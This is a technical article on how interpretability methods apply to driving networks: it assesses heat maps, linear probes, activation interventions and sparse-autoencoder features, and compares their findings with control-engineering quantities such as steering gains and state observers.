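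The tests used image classifiers, not driving networks. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained filter that marks sharp changes in brightness.

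Two other methods, which combine the gradient with the image itself, gave a more misleading result. A bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, so anyone judging by eye would have missed the change in the signs of the values. The signs, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the output, lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random.

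PilotNet's method would fail the first stage of this test because its calculation uses only the convolutional layers. An engineer could fill all three fully connected layers with random numbers, leaving the car unable to steer, and the heat map would stay the same.

The sanity checks have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their results depend on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the checks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

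A stronger test uses a network whose steering cues are known in advance. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) added a small patch to the top left of road images, then trained one copy of a steering network to steer by the patch's brightness and another to ignore it. On 60 new images, they set the patch so that the two copies' steering was equally close to the original network's. To draw each heat map, they searched for a small change to the image that would shift the steering by a fixed amount, and recorded how much each pixel changed.

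The map for the copy that steered by the patch placed 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as chance would predict, compared with 0.7 times for the other copy. The method therefore showed a difference that the steering output did not. But although the first copy's steering hardly changed when the road did, the patch received only about 17 per cent of its map's total weight, because it filled just 4.9 per cent of the image. Someone who didn't know about the patch could easily have taken the other 83 per cent as evidence that the network steered by the road.

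The same method had mixed results elsewhere. After Safaei and colleagues randomised all the steering network's weights, the new maps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals. They also used the maps to measure how far the network's evidence shifted between a real scene and its simulated copy. For steering, these measurements had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with those made using plain gradients.

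### A faithful map of a bad habit

A faithful heat map may show that a network relies on the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imagined car whose camera can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so a network can imitate the recordings well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light would not start braking. A heat map that highlighted the light would correctly show what the network relies on, and masking the light would change the output.

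The researchers' measured evidence comes from simpler tasks. They gave imitators an extra input that showed the previous action, for instance as a number in the corner of the screen in Atari games. In Pong, the imitator with this input predicted the expert's recorded moves better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played.

De Haan and colleagues also point to earlier results from simulated driving. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower error on recordings than one without them (0.834 against 0.989). But when driving, it covered little more than half the distance and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the network without past positions. The collision counts varied widely between runs. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes the same weakness in current planners that rely on the car's own motion history.

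The motion history is a particular problem for heat maps because it often enters the network as a list of numbers, which a map of the camera image cannot show. De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that is also an intervention. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting versions that use different subsets act, or by asking an expert what to do where those versions disagree.

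### Training for clearer maps

Developers can also train a network so that its maps are easier to read. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) adds a term to the training loss that rewards feature maps that are concentrated and peak in different places. If two feature maps respond to the same spot, only the stronger one counts towards the reward there, so training spreads the maps over the scene.

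The network drove better as a result. On a set of routes in the CARLA simulator, its driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, rose from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100. On the secret routes of a public CARLA leaderboard, it scored 70.7, compared with 58.6 for Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's own copy of the original network. However, stop sign violations on the first set of routes rose from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometre, which they attribute to the original network's slower driving.

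The evidence that the maps explain the driving is much weaker. In one simulated town, the highlighted regions covered 30 per cent of the area of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, up from 9 per cent with the original network. But only about 2 per cent of the highlighted area lay on those objects, the same as before. The total brightness of the maps had correlations of 0.12 and 0.19 with the network's two steering outputs, so it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of the variation in either. For one output, the original network's correlation was stronger, at −0.22. Neither overlap nor correlation can show that the steering depends on the highlighted regions, though masking or moving those regions could.

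### Why a location is not a gain

The best evidence that a network uses what its map highlights is for PilotNet's widened regions, the clusters that survived Kim and Canny's filter, and the most-attended cells in VLG-Drive. In each case, researchers changed what the map highlighted and the output changed. Unfiltered attention maps don't generally show what the network uses, since they included many irrelevant regions in Kim and Canny's network and missed relevant objects in PlanT. The three positive results apply only to the networks and scenes tested.

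Even the maps that pass don't show which way the network steers in response to what it sees, which is what a control engineer most needs to know. Suppose someone multiplied the weights and the constant offset in PilotNet's last layer by −1. The network would steer left wherever it used to steer right, and a car off-centre would head for the edge of the road. The heat map would not change, because it depends only on the convolutional layers.

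Multiplying the same numbers by 7 would make every steering command seven times as large but again leave the map unchanged. The lane keeper's gain margin is only 5.9 with a 0.3 s delay, so a network that had the lane keeper's gains before the change would weave out of its lane.

Such changes would show up in the raw values of methods that use the whole network, but the usual display hides them. Taking absolute values removes the sign, and scaling each map to a maximum of 1 removes the overall size. Even with sign and size restored, a gradient map does not give the steering gain, because it leaves out how the pixels change when the car moves.

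A heat map can still save an engineer work by suggesting which part of the scene to move. If it highlights the left lane marking, the engineer can redraw the scene with that marking 0.1 m further left and measure how far, and in which direction, the network's output curvature changes.

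## What can be read from the network's activations, and does the network use it?

A heat map marks a place in the image, but a controller works with quantities, such as an offset in metres or a heading error in radians. A driving network may compute such quantities in its unlabelled activations. Researchers usually look for them with a linear probe, a linear model trained to read one of these quantities from the activations.

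To build a probe for heading error ψ, researchers run the network on many scenes in which they know ψ and save the activations h of one layer. They then choose the weights w and the constant b in

ψ̂ = w·h + b

so that the estimate ψ̂ comes as close as possible to the true ψ. The network itself does not change. To read a category instead of a number, the probe calculates a score for each category and picks the highest.

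*Action-Based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes early probes of this kind on camera-based driving networks. The probes estimated the car's angle to the road and whether a pedestrian, a vehicle or a red light was ahead. Image encoders trained on driving actions gave reliable estimates of the angle. An encoder trained by a different method, without actions, did well on the yes-or-no questions but very poorly on the angle. So learning to drive can make heading error, one of the lane keeper's two inputs, easy to read from a network, but this does not establish that the network uses it to steer.

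### How a probe differs from a state observer

Control engineers also estimate quantities that no sensor measures, using a program called a state observer. The Kalman filter in Doyle's regulator is one. Suppose the lane keeper's camera measured only the offset y. An observer could estimate both the offset and the sideways speed d = vψ:

ŷ′ = d̂ + 4.2(y − ŷ)

d̂′ = v²κ + 9(y − ŷ)

The first term in each line predicts the car's motion, and the second corrects the prediction using the gap between the measured and estimated offsets. Subtracting these lines from the car's equations shows that the estimation errors shrink about eightfold every second, regardless of the car's position or steering. The controller uses ŷ and d̂/v in place of y and ψ. A Kalman filter also calculates how large its errors should be, given the sensor's noise.

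A probe's estimate can have units too, but researchers know its error only as an average over the scenes they tested. The lane keeper steers using its observer's estimate of heading, but a driving network doesn't use the probe's estimate, so it drives the same with or without the probe.

### What a probe's accuracy has to be compared with

High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that the network has computed a quantity. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the input determines all of a network's activations, so they cannot contain information that the input lacks. A flexible enough probe could compute any quantity that the input determines, even if the network had not. Researchers therefore keep the probe simple and train a second one on the raw input. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much easier the network has made the quantity to read.

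Hewitt and Liang proposed another check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They train the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only memorise. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 90 per cent on real labels and 70 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of only 20 points. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers cannot tell whether a probe with low selectivity has found the property or exploited something unrelated.

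The test drives also have to be separate from the training drives, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Babu, Coors and colleagues (2026), in *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token*, probed ORION, a camera-based driving network built around a 32-layer language model. Their probe used the activations after the first layer to identify which of six navigation commands applied, and it was right 97.7 per cent of the time, although the language model never receives the command. But they divided the data by frame, not by route, so the probe could have recognised a junction from its training frames. They acknowledge that the split may have helped the probe.

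Even when a reading passes these checks, the network may not use that quantity to drive. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests on language networks in which probes accurately read properties that the task did not require. When Babu and colleagues passed the activations from each layer of ORION to the network's own planner, the path error was lowest, at 2.11 m, at the last layer. Newly trained readouts recovered much of the lost accuracy from the first layer, so planning information was present early, but not in a form that ORION's planner could use. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change it inside the network and measure the effect on the output.

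### Where will the other cars be?

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined a raw-input baseline with interventions in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They studied three kinds of model: one that imitates recorded driving (behaviour cloning), one that learns by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), and SMART, which forecasts the movements of many vehicles. All three receive numerical lists of vehicles and map features, not camera images.

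The probes predicted where a nearby vehicle would be in one, two, three and four seconds. Jeon and colleagues divided the 100 m square around the car into an 8 by 8 grid, so each cell is 12.5 m wide, or more than three typical lanes. They scored each probe by its F1 averaged over the cells. F1 combines the share of true cases a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The table shows the gain over a probe on the raw input, in percentage points.

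| Training scenes | Imitation, 1 s ahead | Imitation, 4 s ahead | Reinforcement, 1 s ahead | Reinforcement, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

The imitation model's activations therefore became more informative up to about 10,000 scenes, mainly about the next second. Probe scores for other vehicles were still low, with an F1 below 10 per cent, but a probe for the car's own future cell scored above 50 per cent.

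The reinforcement-learning model's driving improved without its signal becoming more readable. Between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes, its rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 6.0 to 2.3 per cent, while its probe's advantage over the raw input shrank at every horizon. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the model came to put more emphasis on its own plan.

More data helped both models ignore distant vehicles, and the probe's advantage became increasingly concentrated on vehicles that would be close to the car a second later. Among those vehicles, however, the signal was not clearly stronger for the ones approaching than for the ones moving away.

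To test how the driving depended on other vehicles, Jeon and colleagues removed them at random from 10,000 scenes. With every other vehicle gone, the car left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The other vehicles therefore affected the driving, but not only as obstacles. The car probably drove worse without them because the training recordings contain few cars driving alone. The effect was smaller in models trained on more scenes.

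### One second before a collision

Jeon and colleagues also examined simulated drives that ended in a collision. For each grid cell, they compared the probability the probe gave shortly before the crash with its average over whole drives. In the imitation model, the signal was weak and scattered 40, 30 and 20 steps before the collision, and concentrated around the car only in the last 10 steps. The simulator runs at 10 steps per second, so those steps last one second, less than the 1.9 s a car travelling at 15 m/s needs to stop when braking at 8 m/s². The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too few cases to analyse.

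They conclude that the models represent the critical vehicle too late to avoid it. The timing fits that explanation, but the probe could also have missed an earlier signal. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that layer, which is weak evidence that it is absent. Comparing the crashes with near misses would help, because if the signal came just as late in the near misses, its lateness could not explain the crashes.

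### Changing the prediction inside the network

The intervention changes the network's internal prediction for one other vehicle. An early layer holds 128 activations, g, for that vehicle. Jeon and colleagues add the probe's own weights for a chosen cell:

g′ = g + (α / |S|) · Σ w_s

Here w_s is the list of 128 weights the probe uses to score that cell at future time s, S is the set of future times, |S| is how many there are, and α sets the strength of the change. The rest of the network then runs on g′ instead of g, and a second probe reads the car's own plan from a later layer.

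In some scenes, they moved the other vehicle's predicted position onto the car's planned path to see whether the car would plan to yield. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed in response.

| Model | Conflict inserted | Prediction corrected | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
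| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The imitation model's decoded plan took a different route in 20 of the 23 cases where the change called for one, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 where the change called for more speed, even when the vehicle in front was made to appear faster.

These results are evidence that the predictions influence planning, but they do not measure how much. The samples are small, so the imitation model's 36 of 59 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 72 per cent. The outcome is also a probe reading, which could have changed while the steering command stayed the same. Because the cells are 12.5 m wide, a plan could move several metres without changing the reading, or change it by moving a few centimetres across a boundary.

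Jeon and colleagues also don't report how often random changes to the prediction altered the decoded plan. They give a few examples of pushing the prediction towards a random cell. In some the plan stayed the same, and in one it zigzagged. Without a count, we can't say how many of the 36 changes would have followed from any push of that size.

### A speed control inside a forecasting model

*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) measured the effect on the model's output. It studied transformers that forecast how road users will move from past positions and maps rather than images. Linear probes could classify a vehicle's speed, acceleration and direction from the hidden activations.

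The researchers built a "control vector" for speed by pairing activations from slow and fast examples, subtracting one from the other in each pair, and extracting the main direction of the differences. They then multiplied this vector by a number τ and added it to the activations while the model made a forecast.

The forecast speed changed almost in proportion to τ. Within a range of 50 per cent either way, a straight line explained 96.9 per cent of the variation. Taş and Wagner then refined the vector with a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into a few active features. This raised the figure to 98.4 per cent, and a τ of −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50 per cent. This steady ratio between an internal change and the output resembles a gain.

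The proportionality depended on the training data. On a second dataset, the speed probe's accuracy was 75.3 per cent, down from 94.5 on the first, and a straight line explained only 27.5 per cent of the variation. This comparison involves only two trained models, but it suggests that the vector works best where the probe reads speed accurately.

The speed vector is also not purely about speed. It lies only 11.5° from the acceleration direction and just as close to the pedestrian-to-vehicle direction, so an engineer who increased "speed" would also shift the other two. Because the forecasts don't control a car, these tests also don't show what would happen in closed loop. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a related idea to a planner, scaling shifts in its internal representation to make the driving style more or less pronounced.

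### Probes on networks that use cameras

A camera network has to detect other vehicles in an image before it can predict their movements. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, tested whether small models that combine images and text do this. They used the CARLA simulator to generate sets of images that differed in only one way, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and tested the probes in a simulated town they had not used for training.

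Probes detected pedestrians almost perfectly at 5 to 20 m and less well at 30 to 50 m. Probes trained on simulated pedestrians at 5 m also worked on real photographs. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole image, the probes could not detect which way a pedestrian was walking. Averaging the left and right parts separately made the direction partly readable at 5 m, so the failure was partly due to averaging over the whole image.

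The researchers also pushed the activations along the probe's direction for "no pedestrian". In the example shown, the model's description of the scene no longer mentioned the person, and most of the rest stayed accurate. The model therefore used that direction to write its description, but the experiment did not involve a driving plan.

Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, trained probes on real drives to estimate the car's own speed in km/h from a model's activations. On 150 separate drives, the probes used five successive frames and had an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h in three general-purpose models. When asked for the speed, the same models were wrong by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h on average. Even the best model barely improved on always answering 20.2 km/h, which would have been wrong by 10.5 km/h on average.

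The speed of other vehicles was much harder to read. Probes that sorted speed into three classes (stopped, slow and moderate) scored between 29 and 50 per cent on six general-purpose models, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5, an Nvidia model trained for driving, reached 61 per cent.

Probes predicted the car's speed three seconds ahead less accurately than a simple baseline. Their error was 7.0 to 8.3 km/h, while assuming that the car would keep its current speed gave an error of 4.1 km/h. The probes' result is therefore weak evidence of a plan.

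### Turning a probe into an observer

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of a driving network failing to act on information that can be read from its activations. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. A linear probe scored 0.998 at telling the two apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths hit the obstacle, including paths in every scene where it was 8 to 12 m away.

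Most plans at 8 m braked nearly to a stop, so the model did respond to the obstacle, but too late. Some obstacles at 8 m left no room to stop. There was enough room from 12 m upwards, since the same model planned no collisions at those distances when Cercola and colleagues gave it the obstacle's exact position and penalised paths that reached it.

They also removed one input at a time to see what the plan depended on. Removing the record of the car's own recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. For sideways movement, the cameras mattered much more.

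Cercola and colleagues then used their probes as an observer. One probe estimated whether there was an obstacle, another estimated its distance in metres, and the penalty used these estimates instead of the exact position. At six simulated sites not used to train the probes, the share of colliding paths fell from 65.0 to 28.6 per cent. The distance estimate was wrong by 3.3 m on average and tended to be too long for close obstacles, which makes the car stop too late. A small attention-based readout that preserved the layout of the image cut the average error to 2.2 m and the share of colliding paths to 11.7 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent when the penalty used the exact position.

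This distance reading has units, a measured error and a defined role in planning, but the measured error did not carry over to a new setting. When Cercola and colleagues moved the probes from CARLA to scenes reconstructed from real drives, the obstacle probe no longer separated blocked lanes from clear ones. Retraining on the new images restored much of the probe's ability to detect vehicles, but it still could not reliably distinguish a stopped car from one driving ahead.

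## Can single internal features be found and turned like gains?

To train a probe, researchers must choose a quantity in advance and label many scenes with it. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring directions, called features, in a network's activations without using labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. They can then raise or lower one feature while the network runs and measure how the planned path changes, much as an engineer might adjust the gain k_ψ and watch the car.

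### Why one neuron responds to several things

Researchers use the term superposition for the overlapping patterns, mentioned earlier, in which networks seem to store more features than they have neurons.

Two neurons, for example, can hold three features if the features' directions are 120° apart:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose these directions stand for a red light, a wet road and a cyclist. The first neuron rises for a red light and falls for either of the others, so its value alone is ambiguous, but the values of both neurons together can identify which is present. If only the road is wet, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot product with each direction is −0.5 for the red light, 1 for the wet road and −0.5 for the cyclist. Discarding the negative values correctly leaves only the wet road.

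Superposition works only if few features are active at a time. With a red light and a wet road, both readings are 0.5, half their true strength. With all three features, the activation is (0, 0), the same as with none. A method for undoing superposition can make use of this limit.

### Training the autoencoder and changing a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to reproduce an activation x of the driving network from a list of feature values z, most of which are zero. In the top-k version,

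z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc·x̃))

x̂ = W_dec·z

Here x̃ is the activation after centring and scaling to a length of 1. The matrix W_enc calculates a value for every feature, TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its value. Training minimises the squared distance between x̃ and x̂. A small extra term trains features that have stopped activating to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. The driving network's weights stay fixed, and nothing in the training refers to roads or steering.

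Researchers then change feature i in one of three ways, convert the new z back into an activation and run the rest of the network:

- add to it: z_i′ = max(0, z_i + α·s_i), where s_i is a typical size for that feature and α sets the strength
- fix it at a constant: z_i′ = c
- switch it off: z_i′ = 0

Adding to a feature, fixing its value and multiplying it are different operations in control terms. Suppose a single internal value h carried the lane keeper's response to heading error, so that h = −k_ψ·ψ and κ = −k_y·y + h. Adding 0.0002 per metre to h makes the car settle 0.5 m to one side of the lane centre. The damping and the stability margins do not change, because the curvature still responds to heading as before. Fixing h or switching it off removes the damping, and the car weaves. Only multiplying h by a factor would turn the gain up or down. A real network is nonlinear, so adding to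 a feature may also change its gains, but a test that records only the new path does not measure those changes.

### Four groups of features in a driving network

Gagvani and colleagues applied the method to the simple trajectory scorer described earlier, in which everything that shapes the candidate paths passes through one vector of 384 numbers. They trained a separate autoencoder on that vector after each of the network's four transformer blocks, using 415,663 frames. Each had 384 features, of which 24 could be active at once. Superposition predicts more features than the vector has numbers, so an autoencoder of this size cannot capture them all, although it can still separate the most common ones.

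They looked for groups among the features of the last block. They first excluded features active in fewer than 0.5 per cent or more than half of 106,360 validation frames, then linked any two that tended to be active in the same frames (a correlation of at least 0.35). This gave four main groups.

| Features in group | Scenes that activate it most | Braking in those scenes, in standard deviations from the mean |
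|---|---|---|
| 64 | straight on, slow or stopped | −0.52 |
| 36 | left turn, slow or stopped | +2.00 |
| 34 | straight on, fast | −0.30 |
| 27 | right turn, slow or stopped | +1.12 |

The groups are fairly robust. A second clustering method, which needs no correlation threshold, put 94.3 per cent of the features in the same groups. When Gagvani and colleagues assigned each frame to its most active group, the group matched the frame's route intent (left, right or straight on) 98.3 per cent of the time.

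This figure is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, route intent is one of the network's inputs and helps set the vector's starting value, so the result shows that the instruction was still present after four blocks of processing, not that the network recognised a turn from the camera. Second, the car is driving straight on in most frames. The accuracies for the three intents (99.8 per cent for straight on, 92.9 for left and 86.4 for right) imply that always answering "straight on" would be right between 78 and 89 per cent of the time.

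Gagvani and colleagues therefore measured how much the camera contributed. They ran 9,000 images through the network, each with all three route intents and two motion histories (a stationary car and a car at a steady 6 m/s). They then divided the variance of the features among the inputs.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Route intent alone | 26.1% |
| Motion history alone | 24.0% |
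| Intent and motion history combined | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image combined with intent, motion history or both | 18.5% |

About a third of the variation depends on the image, and the rest would be the same whatever the camera showed. These shares depend on the inputs chosen, and a wider range of speeds would change them. An engineer who finds a "turning left" feature in this network should first suspect that it repeats the route instruction.

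### Do the features steer as expected?

Changing the camera image while keeping the other inputs the same isolates the image's effect. Gagvani and colleagues used one model to propose a suitable edit for each scene and another to draw it, which gave 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. In one, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to stopping. In another, an added stop sign shortened the planned path. Some edits went wrong. One distorted the scene and deleted parked cars, so a feature's response may be due to more than the intended change.

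The edits also allow a test of whether features work as separate controls. If they do, a feature that rises when the light turns red should make the network brake when it is raised by hand. Gagvani and colleagues took the features that responded most to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian, and compared each feature's response to the edit with the change in braking when they raised the feature. The two had the same sign in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance in its effect on braking.

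That only weakly supports the abstract's claim that steering features produces predictable changes. The best features did behave regularly, though. Gagvani and colleagues raised each feature to three strengths in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active.

| Quantity | Best feature | Change at full strength, in standard deviations | Rank correlation with strength | Share of the feature's measured effects |
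|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 137 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 72% |
| Sideways displacement | 326 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 85% |
| Curvature | 118 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 74% |

Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes, and raising it more nearly always increased braking further. But it ranked first among 340 active features on the same scenes that were used to score it. It also belongs to the group for fast, straight driving, whose top scenes have slightly less braking than average, so someone who named it after its group would have expected raising it to reduce braking.

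The effect of raising a feature was least predictable for curvature, the quantity the lane keeper commands. Across 270 features, Gagvani and colleagues compared each feature's natural correlation with a quantity to the effect of raising the feature on that quantity. For sideways displacement the two correlated at 0.686, but their signs agreed for only 59.7 per cent of features, so a few strong features probably account for much of the correlation. For curvature the signs agreed for 40.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers attribute this to curvature's greater numerical sensitivity. Their curvature measure also ignores whether the path bends left or right, but any steering gain depends on that direction.

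All of these tests were open-loop, so none shows how a raised feature would affect the driving in closed loop.

### Tracing a score back to features

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard studied two other trajectory scorers. GTRS scores a large set of candidate paths with a separate output, or head, for each quality, such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights. iPAD refines a set of proposed paths step by step and predicts one overall score for each. Motzkus and Bernhard placed the autoencoder just before the scoring stage in both models, so every candidate path has its own feature values.

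They traced each head's score to features in three stages. The first, attribution, estimates each feature's influence from a gradient:

α_h,i = (∂f_h/∂z_i)·(z_i − z̄_i)

Here f_h is the output of head h and z̄_i is the feature's average over the dataset. One gradient calculation covers all the features, so the method is fast, but it assumes that the output changes linearly with the features. Suppose a head's output is an S-shaped (logistic) function of one feature whose average is 0 and whose current value is 6. The curve is almost flat at 6, so the attribution is 0.015, although setting the feature back to 0 would lower the output by 0.50.

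The second stage, activation patching, makes that replacement. For the features with the highest attributions, Motzkus and Bernhard set each feature in turn to its average, reran the heads and recorded the average size of the change:

I_h,i = mean of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with z_i replaced by z̄_i)|

The last stage kept only the links whose influence on a head exceeded a set fraction of the strongest link's. The result is called a circuit, a map of which features affect which scores.

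Motzkus and Bernhard drew the circuit for a group of GTRS features that respond to a car ahead. These features influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights. They conclude that the network had learned a correlation, because a car close in front often means a junction or a queue at a light. When they repeated the calculation for paths that would hit the car ahead, the same features had much more influence on the collision heads, as they should.

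Patching shows that the traffic-light head uses these features. It is less certain that the head uses the car itself, because the name "car ahead" is based on the scenes that activate a feature most. If many of those scenes are queues at junctions, the feature may respond to both the car and the junction. Editing the car out of the image but leaving the junction would help to separate the two. The patching formula takes absolute values, so the circuit doesn't show whether a car ahead raises or lowers the traffic-light score.

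Motzkus and Bernhard got a clearer result from a simpler test. When they removed the image from iPAD's rear camera, the features did not change, and they found no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera. The network did not use the camera, probably because its training data never required it. An engineer can find this out without an autoencoder by blanking the camera and comparing the planned paths.

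### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. They picked three features from the circuit analysis: 177, which negatively influenced several heads, and 59 and 71, which correlated closely with 177. They switched off all three and scored the chosen paths on NAVSIM.

| | Autoencoder inserted | Three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
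| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original network, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524. The intervention made the car more cautious. It stayed on the road more often and collided less often, but made about 16 per cent less progress.

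The improvement over 0.496 must come from the three features, since nothing else changed. The 0.069 improvement over the original network's 0.524 is harder to interpret, because the choice of autoencoder can also change the score. Inserting other top-k autoencoders, with every feature left on, gave scores between 0.418 and 0.552, a range of 0.134, or almost twice the improvement.

Motzkus and Bernhard describe no separate data for choosing the features, so they may have fitted their choice to the same scenes used for the final score. They also report no results for other sets of three features. Scores for a few random sets would show how unusual the improvement is, and a test on new drives would show whether it holds there. Giving the collision and drivable-area heads more weight when choosing a path might produce the same caution without an autoencoder, so that would also be a useful comparison.

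Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as improved closed-loop behaviour, but NAVSIM scores plans in open loop, and good NAVSIM results often did not carry over to closed-loop driving in Gao and colleagues' tests. Of the four tests of a signal, the three features pass the test of being used, because switching them off changes the plan. They do not yet pass the test of being readable, because Motzkus and Bernhard do not say what any of them responds to on the road.

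### From a feature to a steering gain

The effect of raising a feature is only part of a steering gain. If the car turns by a small angle Δψ and each feature changes by Δz_i as a result, the change in commanded curvature is roughly

Δκ = Σ (∂κ/∂z_i)·Δz_i + remainder

Raising a feature by hand measures ∂κ/∂z_i, the effect of the feature on the command. The engineer also needs Δz_i, the change in the feature when the car's heading changes, and neither driving study turned the car to measure it. The remainder is the part of the response that the autoencoder does not reconstruct.

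In an invented example, turning the car by 0.01 radians raises one feature by 0.5, and each unit of that feature changes the curvature by −0.0004 per metre. The turn also raises a second feature by 0.2, and each unit of that one changes the curvature by +0.0001 per metre. Together, the two features change the curvature by −0.00018 per metre. If the network's measured response is −0.00028 per metre, the same as the lane keeper's, more than a third of the response does not pass through these two features. The sum can also jump, because a small turn may cause another feature to replace one of the top k.

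Features have no natural units either. Gagvani and colleagues raise each one in steps based on its typical size, so equal steps on two features are not comparable. Robotics researchers have come closer to a physical measurement. They have tested single features in closed loop, mostly in simulation, in vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) gave each feature a name such as "arm moves down next" if the name was true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature was active, and checked the names on new episodes. They then fixed one feature in a model called OpenVLA at 1.5 times its highest recorded value. For 12 of 14 directions of motion, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent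 to at least 92 per cent. Where they measured distance, the arm moved 5 to 22 cm along that axis within 20 steps. Fixing other features at the same multiple had little effect.

The same test on another model, π0.5, gave the opposite sign. One feature accurately predicted motion in one direction along an axis, but when Ahmed and colleagues fixed it at a high value, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36 to 6 per cent. Probes trained to predict the same decisions also pointed the wrong way, so the autoencoder did not cause the reversal. In the lane keeper, a heading gain of the wrong sign gives negative damping, and every small weave grows. An engineer therefore has to measure the sign of a feature's effect, even when the feature predicts the car's next movement well.

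A feature can have a clear meaning without having a useful effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) raised a π0.5 feature that was active just before a grasp, and the simulated arm hovered above the object without picking it up. When they raised a feature for carrying an object, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. But they report that many features with equally clear meanings had little effect or an unpredictable one.

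### Do features act independently and last?

The lane keeper's designer can change k_ψ and leave k_y alone, but features overlap much more. In GTRS, several features respond to a car ahead and differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) switched off single features in robot models and found no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*). They take this as a sign that several features carry the same information. A feature that does nothing when switched off may still matter, because others can take over.

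Features can also combine things that always occur together in training. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its usual location vary together in every learned feature, so steering one feature cannot show which of the two the robot relies on. They separated the two by replacing whole sets of activations with recorded ones. A real robot arm then went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, although they had moved the object 10–15 cm away. In a driving network, a "stop line" feature could likewise turn out to represent junctions of a certain layout.

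The researcher also chooses the number of features, which affects what each one means. In GTRS, when the autoencoder had 256 features, the best single features had an average correlation of 0.85 with the car's speed, acceleration and route command. With 1,024 features, the average fell to 0.76 or 0.80, depending on how many could be active at once, because the information was spread over more features.

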